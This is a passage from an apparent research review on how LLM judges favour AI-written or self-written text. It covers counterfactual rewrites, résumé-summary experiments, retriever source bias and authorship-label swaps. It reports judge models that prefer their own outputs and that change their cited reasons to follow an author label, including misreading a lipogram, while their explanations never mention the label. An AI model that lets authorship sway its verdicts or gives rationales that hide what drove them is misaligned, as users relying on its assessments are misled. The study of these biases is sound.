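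But o1's messages were also better on average, with a mean of 8.5 against about 7.9 for the assistants, so the difference in pass rates reflects both a higher average and a smaller spread. Part of the assistants' spread also comes from comparing nine people with one model. The assistants' individual averages ran from 6.0 to 9.6. The lowest belonged to someone who typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution, and the highest to a co-instructor of the course, who beat o1. The best feedback often came from the co-instructor. This fits the example's prediction for a high bar, but a single excellent teacher would produce the same result.

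Texts by several models would probably vary more in quality than o1's feedback did, and texts by one skilled writer would vary less than the assistants' feedback did. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread in each set of texts they compare. They can also compare pass rates at different bars. If the AI texts have an advantage at a low bar but a disadvantage at a high one, unequal spread is affecting the results. Spread has little effect at a bar near the shared average, so a difference in pass rates that remains there is much better evidence of bias.

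## Rewriting a text while keeping its content

Researchers can have an AI rewrite a human text, or a person rewrite an AI text, instead of searching for two texts that happen to be equally good. The rewrite, called a counterfactual version, presents the same content in another author's words. If the content stays the same, a judge that prefers one version must be responding to the wording.

Content and wording can come from different authors, which gives four possible texts:

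| | Human wording | AI wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human content | The original human text | An AI's rewrite of the human text |
| AI content | A person's rewrite of the AI text | The original AI text |

Comparing a human text with an AI's rewrite of it shows the effect of wording, since a person chose the content of both. To measure the effect of content, a person can rewrite the AI text in their own words, and the judge can compare that version with the human text, since people worded both. Suppose a judge picks the AI text over the human one 80% of the time. If it picks the person's rewrite of the AI text just as often, the AI's content explains the preference. If the rate drops to 50%, the AI's wording explains it.

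Researchers can also have another model rewrite both texts. Both texts then share that model's style, so any remaining preference should come from the content. The drop in preference shows how much of it depended on the authors' styles. Most experiments use this method or have an AI rewrite human text. Having people rewrite AI text is slower, and the result would depend on how well they write.

### Replacing the summary on a résumé

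In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang began with 2,484 résumés from LiveCareer.com that job seekers in 24 occupational fields had written before LLMs came into wide use. The researchers kept the 2,245 with a usable summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. They removed this paragraph, gave an LLM the rest of the résumé and asked it to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of lengths in the middle half of the human summaries. Everything else stayed the same.

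Nine LLMs served as both writers and judges. Each judge saw only two summaries of the same person, one written by a human and one by the judge itself, in random order. It had to choose which candidate's résumé was stronger in relevance, skills and experience, answering "A" or "B".

Xu, Li and Jiang measured bias in two ways, both borrowed from research on algorithmic fairness. Statistical parity is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own summary, minus the share in which it picks the human one. A judge that picks its own half the time scores 0, and one that picks its own 75% of the time scores 50 points. GPT-4o picked its own summary in all but 27 of the 2,245 pairs, a gap of 97.6 points. Like any raw preference rate, this gap combines differences in quality with bias.

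Equal opportunity takes quality into account:

bias = P(judge picks its own | its own is better) − P(judge picks the human one | the human one is better)

Suppose human readers prefer the AI summary in 60 of 100 pairs and the human summary in 40. The judge agrees with them on 57 of the 60 (95%) and 10 of the 40 (25%), so its bias is 70 points. A judge that guessed at random would score 0, because it would agree with the readers half the time in both groups. Subtracting a human or panel preference rate instead can make guessing look like bias.

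The measure can still show bias in an unbiased judge, because it accounts for which summary is better but not by how much. Suppose the quality gap is large when the AI summary is better (3 in log-odds) and small when the human one is better (0.5). An unbiased judge would pick the better summary 95% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, which gives an equal opportunity bias of 33 points.

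### Estimating bias with style controls

Equal opportunity requires knowing which summary is better, and Xu, Li and Jiang estimated this in two ways. One was a conditional logistic regression, a statistical model that compares the two summaries within each pair:

log-odds that the judge picks its own summary = β + effects of measured differences between the summaries

The researchers used a text-analysis program called LIWC to measure features including length, long words, pronouns and emotional tone. They also measured how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. These measures stand in for the quality gap, and β is the preference that would remain if the two summaries scored the same on all of them. GPT-4o's β was 2.31, which means it would then pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%, a bias of 82 percentage points.

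The table gives the gaps in percentage points. In the last two columns, the LLMs revised the human summary instead of writing a new one.

| Judge | New summary, raw | New summary, with controls | Revised summary, raw | Revised summary, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
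| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 90.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 91.2 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 50.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −11.0 | −5.9 |

The paper's main result, a bias of 67% to 82%, covers the first six models. These figures are the gap between how often a model picked the AI summary and how often it picked the human one, so they correspond to picking the AI summary about 83% to 91% of the time.

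Most of what Xu, Li and Jiang call self-preference looks like a preference for AI summaries in general. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it picked DeepSeek's about 70% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over the other models', but with controls the bias was only 12 to 16 points, compared with 72 against human writers. Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no preference between its own summaries and the other models'.

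The preference was smaller in a simulated hiring round, where a judge chose four finalists from ten summaries, a human and an AI version for each of five candidates. The judge picked the AI versions 23 to 60 percentage points more often than the human ones, depending on the occupation. It also had to compare candidates with different qualifications, so the paired test may exaggerate how much wording matters in real screening.

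### Was quality held constant?

The AI summaries often contained more information than the human ones. In one résumé summary, the applicant wrote that they wanted a customer service job and had a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé lists a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, Microsoft Office skills, and jobs as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge that sees only these two summaries has good reason to think the second describes a stronger candidate. If it saw the whole résumé with each summary, it would find those facts in both versions.

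The length limit also applied only to the AI. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and a quarter had 32 words or fewer. GPT-4o-mini's ranged from 49 to 79 words, and 49% of them included a number, compared with 37% of the human ones, according to an earlier version of the paper. The regression controls for length and for similarity to the résumé, but neither control measures how many relevant qualifications a summary mentions.

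The revision experiment addresses this problem by having each LLM improve the wording of the human summary without adding or removing facts. With controls, the bias of the six larger models fell to between 47% and 69%. Their average β fell by about a third, from 1.93 to 1.33. GPT-4o's fell by more than half, while GPT-4-turbo's hardly changed. So extra content probably explains part of the preference for the new summaries, but most of the larger models' preference persists when the AI changes only the wording. The revision figures are better estimates of that preference than the headline range.

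The style controls are harder to interpret because the features they measure can be signs of both quality and authorship. If a judge likes long words because machines use them, controlling for long words removes some of the bias the researchers want to measure. If AI summaries are better organized in a way that no word count captures, that advantage stays in β and looks like bias. GPT-4o's raw preference is 4.4 in log-odds, and the controls account for 2.1 of it. The true bias is larger than the remaining 2.3 if the 2.1 reflects a preference for machine style, and smaller if the 2.3 includes unmeasured quality.

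GPT-4o also picked the human summary only 27 times. The researchers had only these 27 cases to estimate the effects of more than a dozen measures, so the division between style and authorship is uncertain. The division also depends on which measures are used. The earlier version used a somewhat different set, and GPT-4o's β was 2.71, equivalent to a bias of about 88 points.

### What the annotators add

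As a second check, 18 people recruited through Prolific compared summaries without knowing who wrote them. There were six comparisons, three between a model and human writers and three between two models. A different group of three people judged each comparison, and each person saw 30 pairs. They rated both summaries in a pair for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, and then chose the better one.

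The earlier version reported a 100% equal opportunity bias against human writers for all three models tested this way, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that always picks its own summary scores 100% whether the annotators preferred the human one in 3 of 30 pairs or in 20. GPT-4o picked its own 98.8% of the time, so it had about a 70% chance of picking its own in all 30 pairs. The revised version omits the 100% figure and reports only that the models consistently picked their own summaries, even when annotators thought the human ones were better.

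The annotators and the judges also answered different questions. The annotators had a link to the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, while the judges chose the stronger candidate without seeing the résumé. An annotator could reasonably prefer a modest, accurate summary that a judge had no reason to pick. The sample is too small for precise estimates. In the comparisons between models, Llama's bias toward its own summaries over GPT-4o's was 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47.

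An attempt to reduce the bias gives stronger evidence of it. Xu, Li and Jiang told the judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumés, and to focus only on the quality of the content. With controls, the bias fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. The summaries stayed the same, so Llama's original preference can't have been a fixed response to their quality. Still, a judge told to focus on content may give less weight to polished wording, whoever wrote it.

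### Giving both texts the same style

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues tried the third-model method on pairs of AI answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style or a humorous one, and the researchers removed it from the panel that served as the gold judgment. They then compared each judge's DBG score, its preference for its own answers minus the panel's preference for them, before and after the rewriting:

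| Judge | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All four scores fell, which fits the idea that judges respond partly to the style of their own answers. But the largest fall could happen without any change in bias, because the DBG score counts guessing as bias. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B guesses, and rewriting makes its answers more competitive, so the panel picks them 43% of the time instead of 31%. Its score then falls from 19 to 7 even though it is still guessing. The two larger judges are less likely to be guessing, but with 500 questions their falls amount to about 10 and 4 verdicts.

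The check that the rewriting preserved the content was also weak. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had a model convert the original and rewritten answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then plotted them. The two sets of points largely overlapped. Such a plot can show that a rewritten answer is still on the same topic, but it would probably not reveal a missing caveat or a corrected error.

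### Changing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) made a much smaller change. Five LLMs answered multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that averaged 4,200 words, and explained their choices. The same models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but its answer was correct in only 66%.

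Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then chose two words in the judge's own explanation to be replaced with synonyms. After this change, judges were less likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong. In a test on 500 examples, people rated the original and altered versions as equal in quality. The synonyms might still have made the explanations slightly worse, so Mahbub and Feng also showed the altered pairs to judges that had written neither answer. These judges' preferences shifted much less than those of judges whose own words had changed.

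This is some of the best evidence that wording affects a preference independently of quality, because the content hardly changed and the researchers checked for a loss of quality in two ways. They found a similar result for computer code. When they rewrote programs by two Llama models in a different coding style, without changing the programs' test results, the models became better at judging the pairs in which their own program was wrong. But both experiments compare only AI texts, so they can't measure a preference for AI texts over human ones.

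Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words. They expected the preference for the judge's own wrong answers to shrink further, but it grew. They think that a judge that can't distinguish the answers by style picks the one it agrees with, which is usually its own. The rewriting itself may also explain the result, because only the rival's answer was rewritten, so any lost detail weakened only that answer. Judges that had written neither answer could test this, as they did for the synonyms.

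To put a judge's own writing style in conflict with the answer it had chosen, the researchers had the judge write an explanation for the rival's correct choice and the rival write one for the judge's wrong choice. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice when it came with their own explanation, while the two weaker ones became less likely to. The stronger judges' shift could reflect a preference for their own style, but a stronger model probably also writes a more convincing explanation, especially for a correct answer.

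### Rewritten passages in search results

Search researchers have used AI rewrites on a larger scale. A neural retriever converts a query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well the lists match. Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that such retrievers often rank an LLM's version of a passage above the human original, which they called source bias. They also built Cocktail, a benchmark that adds LLM-written counterparts with the same meaning to existing collections of human passages. They checked a sample by hand and found that the meanings matched closely.

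In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 Cocktail datasets. For the top five results of each search, they subtracted the LLM-written passages' share from the human-written passages' share, giving more weight to higher ranks. The score is −1 if all five passages are LLM-written and +1 if all five are human-written. If LLM-written passages take the first two places and human-written passages the next three, the score is −0.11.

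Five of the retrievers had learned from searches in which certain passages were marked as relevant. All 70 of their scores were negative, from −0.01 to −0.34, though some were too small to distinguish from zero. The other eight had mixed results, and some strongly favored human passages. The LLM passages were often shorter than the human ones, but the five retrievers still preferred the LLM text when Huang and colleagues tested longer versions.

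To test whether the training caused the preference, the researchers trained three of the other retrievers on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search questions with relevant passages marked. On MS MARCO, Contriever's score fell from +0.28 to +0.01, and SimCSE's fell from +0.38 to −0.05. Across the three retrievers and 14 datasets, 34 of 42 scores moved toward LLM text. The other eight had already favored LLM text and moved away from it.

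Huang and colleagues suggest that passages marked as relevant are more likely than other passages to have some traits typical of LLM text, such as low perplexity. A retriever that learns to favor text resembling the marked passages would then favor LLM text. But the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's scores was at most 0.033 in magnitude, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in the scores.

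*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also traces the bias to training but finds that perplexity does not explain it. Training on MS MARCO consistently produced a preference for LLM text, and training on LLM-written passages strengthened it. Training on one human-written collection, NQ320K, produced a preference for human text instead, while training on another, SciFact, had no consistent effect. It is still unclear what the retrievers learn from MS MARCO that makes them favor LLM text.

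These retrievers don't write passages, so they can't be favoring their own work. A system can therefore learn to prefer AI wording from examples of what answers a question, without any information about authorship. LLMs learn partly from human ratings of answers, so some of their preference for AI text might arise similarly. But Cocktail controls for meaning, not clarity, and a clearer passage may deserve a higher rank.

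### When the judge has to find an answer

A study of retrieval-augmented generation, in which an LLM answers a question from passages found by a search system, seems to contradict these results. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yen-Shan Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 questions with human-written passages from MS MARCO and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search questions. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B rewrote each passage but kept the fact that answered the question. The same two models then scored the passages from 1 to 5, either for general quality or for how well they would help answer the question.

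The table shows how much higher the AI versions scored than the human originals:

| Judge | Dataset | Scored for quality: GPT / LLaMA version | Scored for answering: GPT / LLaMA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | +0.13 / +0.19 | +0.07 / +0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | MS MARCO | +0.13 / +0.20 | +0.02 / 0.00 |
| LLaMA-2 | Natural Questions | +0.21 / +0.24 | +0.44 / +0.56 |
| LLaMA-2 | MS MARCO | +0.32 / +0.37 | +0.16 / +0.23 |

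When GPT-3.5 scored passages on how well they answered the question, the AI versions had no significant advantage. The claim in the paper's title fits GPT-3.5 but not LLaMA-2, which still scored the AI versions significantly higher on both datasets, and by a wider margin than before on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 also gave LLaMA's versions higher quality scores than its own, so its preference in that test was for AI wording in general.

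In a second experiment, models answered questions using pairs of passages. Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues found no overall tendency for the models to rely on passages they had written themselves. The models favored passages with the correct answer, even when they couldn't have answered the question unaided. So a preference for AI wording can shrink or disappear when the task depends on a specific fact. Choosing a product description or résumé summary rarely depends on one, which may be one reason the preference is so strong in those tasks.

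### What a paraphrase changes

Even a rewrite that keeps every fact can be better than the original. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Filip Miletić and Neele Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from computational linguistics papers written in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They used ten prompts modeled on ones their colleagues and students used for their own writing. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 of the passages with their rewrites, without being told which was which.

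On a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference, the readers favored the AI version by 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for how exciting it was to read, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness. The trustworthiness result was not statistically significant. The AI versions also used longer words and less varied vocabulary, and the model often removed references. Paraphrasing can therefore change clarity, style and sometimes content at once. A judge that prefers an AI paraphrase prefers its wording as a whole, and machine authorship or machine style may explain only part of that preference.

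The clarity result gives a rough idea of how much of the résumé preference better wording might explain. The readers' ratings leaned toward the AI versions by 0.38 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, readers would favor the AI version for clarity about 65% of the time, or 0.6 in log-odds. In the résumé revision experiment, the raw preferences of the six larger judges ranged from 2.2 to 3.3 in log-odds. An unbiased judge would have to be about 3.5 to 5.4 times as consistent as these readers to reach that level on clarity alone. The comparison is loose because the texts and the rewriting models differ, but it suggests that clarity is only part of the explanation.

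Rewriting also may not make a text clearer. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of abstracts from machine learning papers: the original, a rewrite of it by Llama 3.1 8B, and a new abstract that the same model wrote from the full paper. The 33 readers who weren't told who wrote each version gave average clarity scores of 0.63 to the originals, 0.82 to the rewrites and 0.81 to the new abstracts, on a scale from −2 to 2, but the differences were not significant. If LLM judges compared the same three versions, the gap between the original and the rewrite would show their preference for AI wording, and the gap between the rewrite and the new abstract would show the effect of letting the AI choose the content. The readers' scores would show how much of either gap people also see.

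## Changing only the stated author

Rewriting a text usually changes its clarity along with its style. Researchers can instead keep the text the same and change only what they tell the judge about the author. Quality then can't explain any difference between the judge's verdicts.

The fullest form of the design has three conditions. In the blind condition, the judge compares a human text with an AI text and sees only the letters A and B. In the true-label condition, it also sees who wrote each one. In the false-label condition, the researchers swap the labels, so the AI text carries the human author's name and the human text carries the AI's. In log-odds, the judge's tendency to choose the AI text is:

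- blind: text effect
- true labels: text effect − label effect
- false labels: text effect + label effect

The text effect is everything the two texts contribute, including the quality gap and any preference for AI wording. The label effect is the shift in preference toward whichever text is labeled as human-written. Half the difference between the two labeled conditions gives the label effect, and half their sum gives the text effect. Swapping the order of two answers similarly separates a preference from a position effect.

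### One bus story, two names

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran all three conditions with both human and LLM judges. The human-written texts came from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin used 30 of the styles and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in each, with one-line instructions such as "Rewrite the story as a sonnet." Judges saw the name of a style and two versions of the story, and chose the version that matched the style better.

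The 556 human participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged five pairs in a single condition, so nobody in the blind group saw any mention of AI. Thirteen LLMs judged every pair three times in each condition. GPT-4 was not among them. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI version, including later experiments in which only LLMs were judges:

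| Judges | Labels | Blind | True labels | False labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Queneau / GPT-4 | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 LLMs | Queneau / GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 13 LLMs | "Human-authored" / "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| 13 LLMs, no random sampling | "Human-authored" / "AI-authored" | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |
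| 13 LLMs | "a human" / "an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

Without labels, the LLMs had no overall preference between Queneau and GPT-4. With labels, they favored the passage labeled human. The label effect works out at 0.72 in log-odds for the LLMs, about 2.5 times the 0.28 for people. Given two equally good passages, the LLMs would choose the one labeled human 67% of the time, compared with 57% for people. Both passages in each labeled pair had a label, so the experiment can't show whether the judges favored the "human" label or avoided the "AI" label.

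All 13 LLMs had a larger effect than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the largest, and Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest.

The original labels set a celebrated author against a commercial product, so they differed in more than whether the author was a person or a machine. Haverals and Martin therefore tried the plainer labels, and they describe the resulting effects as comparable in size. The shift was in the same direction, but it was a third smaller with the neutral labels and more than 40% smaller with the award-winning AI label. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a drop, so the famous name probably caused part of the original effect. People never saw the neutral labels, so the 2.5-fold difference between LLMs and people applies only to the original ones. That difference may also depend on the task. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that information about the source biased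 people more than LLMs when judging fallacies in arguments.

A second experiment tested whether the effect was limited to GPT-4's writing. Fourteen LLMs each wrote a text in each of the 30 styles, and each of the 14 then judged all 420 texts against Queneau's versions. They chose the AI text 54.5% of the time when blind, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with false ones, a shift of 25.8 points between true and false labels. The shift ranged from −6.7 to +70 points depending on which model judged and which wrote, but leaving out any one model barely changed the average.

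All the human texts came from one book, Wright's 1958 translation, which may well have been in the LLMs' training data. If a judge recognized a passage, it could discount a label crediting GPT-4, and the measured effect would then be too small. The judges were also asked only which version fit a style, and labels may affect them differently when they recommend products or grade essays.

### Reasons that follow the label

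In the second experiment, the LLMs gave a short explanation after each choice. Haverals and Martin matched each judge's explanations for the same two texts under true and false labels, which gave 5,846 matched cases. The judge reversed its choice in 32.5% of them. Because the net shift was 25.8 points, the judge must have switched toward the text with the human label in about 29% of cases and away from it in about 3%.

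The explanations changed along with the choices. Queneau's science fiction version uses invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". Claude Sonnet 4 praised this vocabulary when the passage was labeled as human-written and called it excessive when the passage was labeled as AI-written. To measure how often this happened, three LLMs coded every explanation for six kinds of argument without seeing the labels. Two people had first tested the coding scheme on 98 cases. When a judge discussed vocabulary, genre or adherence to a formal rule in both explanations, the argument switched to the other text about 30% of the time. The rate was only 9% for arguments about clarity and 13% for arguments about novelty. Queneau's versions are often odder and harder to follow than the AI ones, and this difference is apparently plain enough for judges to notice whatever the label.

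Labels also changed judgments about a checkable fact. One of the 30 styles is the lipogram, here a story without the letter "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, and GPT-4's uses it nine times. The LLMs chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials with true labels and in 23 of 36 when the label said that a person had written it. GPT-4o mini justified its choice by saying that the text left out the letter throughout. People chose GPT-4's version less often with the false label, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31. The samples are small, but this is the clearest case in the study of a label overriding quality. An author's name can be reasonable evidence when readers can't check something themselves, such as whether a medical claim is true, but they can check a story for the letter "e".

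A judge model's explanation may not reveal that an authorship label affected its choice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all of the texts, so neither AI wording nor self-preference could affect the result. The researchers told the models, for example, that one text came from a person and the other from an LLM, then swapped the labels. The models' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

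The labels had their clearest effect on the stories. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the prompt credited it to a person and the second to an LLM, and 61% of the time when the prompt swapped the labels. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points. On the factual answers, the shifts were only 6 and 4 verdicts out of 100. Marioriyad and colleagues rank the labels from expert to human to LLM to unknown source, but several steps in this ranking rest on differences this small. They tested the "expert" label only with GPT-4o, on the factual answers, and only against "unknown".

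The largest shift in the experiment came from changing the stated dates rather than the stated author. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the prompt dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% of the time with the dates swapped. LLM judges may therefore respond to many kinds of remark about a text, perhaps because including a remark in the prompt suggests that the user considers it relevant. Some of their apparent bias for or against AI authors could come from this general responsiveness.

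*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dependence on labels in how people and LLM judges assess trust. According to Chae and colleagues, it found that LLM judges focused more on the author label than on the content. People may also rely on labels to judge faster, since Haverals and Martin's participants took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 seconds with them.

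### Naming the model

Labels can also affect how AI models judge each other's text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts by all three, without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Without labels, each model chose its own text 45% to 50% of the time, while an even split would be 33%. With true labels, all three judges preferred Claude's text most. The score for Claude's text fell from 60% under its own name to 18% under Gemini's.

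That fall combines two changes, because the false labels rotated among all three texts. When Claude's text carried Gemini's name, ChatGPT's text carried Claude's, so Claude's text lost a favored label and a competitor gained it. The labels' reputations may also affect scores. If Claude gives a higher score to a text labeled "Claude", it may be favoring itself or responding to a general opinion that Claude writes well. The other judges also gave higher scores to texts labeled "Claude", which fits the second explanation.

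### Labels that say only "yours" or "another's"

Chae and colleagues avoided the influence of reputation by not naming any model. They also kept the models' own wording out of the test by giving ten LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. Each model selected 20 as the most useful for writing a single story, and did this 30 times. The ten models then judged the resulting 300 selections. The models chose differently enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

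In the blind experiment, each judge scored every selection three times, from 1 to 7, for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story seemed worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 lower. But most of the other judges also rated the selections by Kimi and GPT-5.5 highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model that separates these influences:

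score = average + self-preference + judge's severity + quality of the selecting model + quality of this selection

Across all ten judges, the estimated self-preference was +0.18 points. It fell to +0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent values in every category.

The formula can make a judge that hardly distinguishes between selections appear to prefer its own. Suppose other judges score Llama's selections a point below average. Llama's expected score for them is then a point below its own average too. If Llama gives nearly everything the same score, its own selections end up about a point higher than expected, and the formula counts that point as self-preference. Indifference can also look like bias in the comparisons to human readers and panels.

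The average self-preference was near zero, but when Chae and colleagues let it differ from judge to judge, it varied with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some judges may therefore have favored their own selections while others marked them down. The result is also weaker evidence against a preference for familiar text than Chae and colleagues suggest. They argue that judges who liked what was familiar would have preferred their own characteristic selections. But Wataoka and colleagues propose that self-preference depends on how probable the words are to the judge, and this experiment was designed to remove differences in wording.

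For the labeled experiment, the researchers paired selections that each judge had scored about equally when blind, one of its own and one by another model. The judge then scored each selection twice under different descriptions, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", and repeated each judgment three times. The average scores were:

| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
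|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label raised scores by about 0.43 points, whether or not it was true. Scores within each column are similar because of the matching, so they are weak evidence about self-preference, but comparing the columns is valid because they use the same selections.

All ten judges scored selections higher under "your own" than under "another". Compared with their blind scores, six judges scored higher under "your own" and lower under "another". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "your own", GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "another", and Llama 4 Maverick scored lower under both. The comparisons with blind scores are less certain than the gap between the two labels, because the labeled prompt also included a remark that the selection had been made "as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative".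 The blind prompt did not include this remark, and the remark might change a score regardless of the stated author.

To see whether the effect extended to prose, Chae and colleagues had the same ten models write 90 research proposals and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite them in a common style. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 on a scale from 1 to 10, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect was smaller than for the story selections.

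Both labels attribute the text to an AI, since the judge is itself a language model. The experiment therefore shows how the judges respond to "mine" and "not mine", but not how they would treat a text they believed a person had written.

### One document, several file names

*Same Text, Different Filename*, by Sergey Popov of Cardiff University, included both human and AI names and used much weaker labels. Popov took four unpublished documents he had written without AI help: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an economics exam answer and part of a popular book. He gave each one six file names: the plain "Document.md" and versions ending in "from_Sergey", "from_Chen", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" and "from_Gemini". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored the writing quality of every document under every file name 152 times,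 on a scale from 0 to 10, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

Popov reports differences between groups of labels. Working back from those differences gives the average change that each name made to the score of the plainly named file:

| Judge | Own company's model | Rival models | Sergey | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
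| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Popov found that AI names lowered the scores given by GPT and Gemini but raised Claude's, compared with the average for the plain file and "Sergey". Claude gave a higher score to a file with any name on it, and the increase was about the same for an AI's name as for a person's, which suggests that it was not favoring AI authors over human ones. GPT and Gemini scored documents higher with a human name and lower with an AI name. None of the three strongly preferred its own company's name to its rivals' names, and only Gemini preferred it at all.

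These average effects are small on a 10-point scale, but some effects on individual documents are larger. Claude scored the book extract 0.56 points lower under its own name than under its rivals' names, and the exam answer 0.75 points higher. For one document, Claude's average scores under the six names differed by as much as 0.85 points, which is 44% of the gap between its best-scored and worst-scored documents. Popov estimates that only 19% of the variation that labels caused in Claude's scores was consistent across documents, compared with 57% for GPT and 62% for Gemini. These shares are rough because they come from only four documents. The 152 repetitions make the averages precise for these texts, but they don't show how a judge would score other texts.

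The effect also depended on how the model received the document. The service Popov used removed the names of uploaded files, so he put the file name in the prompt with the text. Through that service, adding Claude's name raised Claude's score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When he pasted the same text into Claude's own software, the scores were 5.57 and 5.58, and when he uploaded actual files there, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an informal check on one document, but the effect changed direction with the delivery method, which makes it hard to interpret as a consistent bias for or against Claude's writing.

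A second study replaced the four human documents with 90 AI-written ones. Models from the same three companies each wrote a text for 30 briefs, divided among academic texts, general essays and reports. Popov added the human name "Catherine" and the uninformative ending "v2", and collected 25,920 ratings. The AI names now lowered scores relative to human names for all three judges:

| Judge | Own company's text, plain file name | Own name instead of a rival's, on own company's text | AI names instead of human names |
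|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

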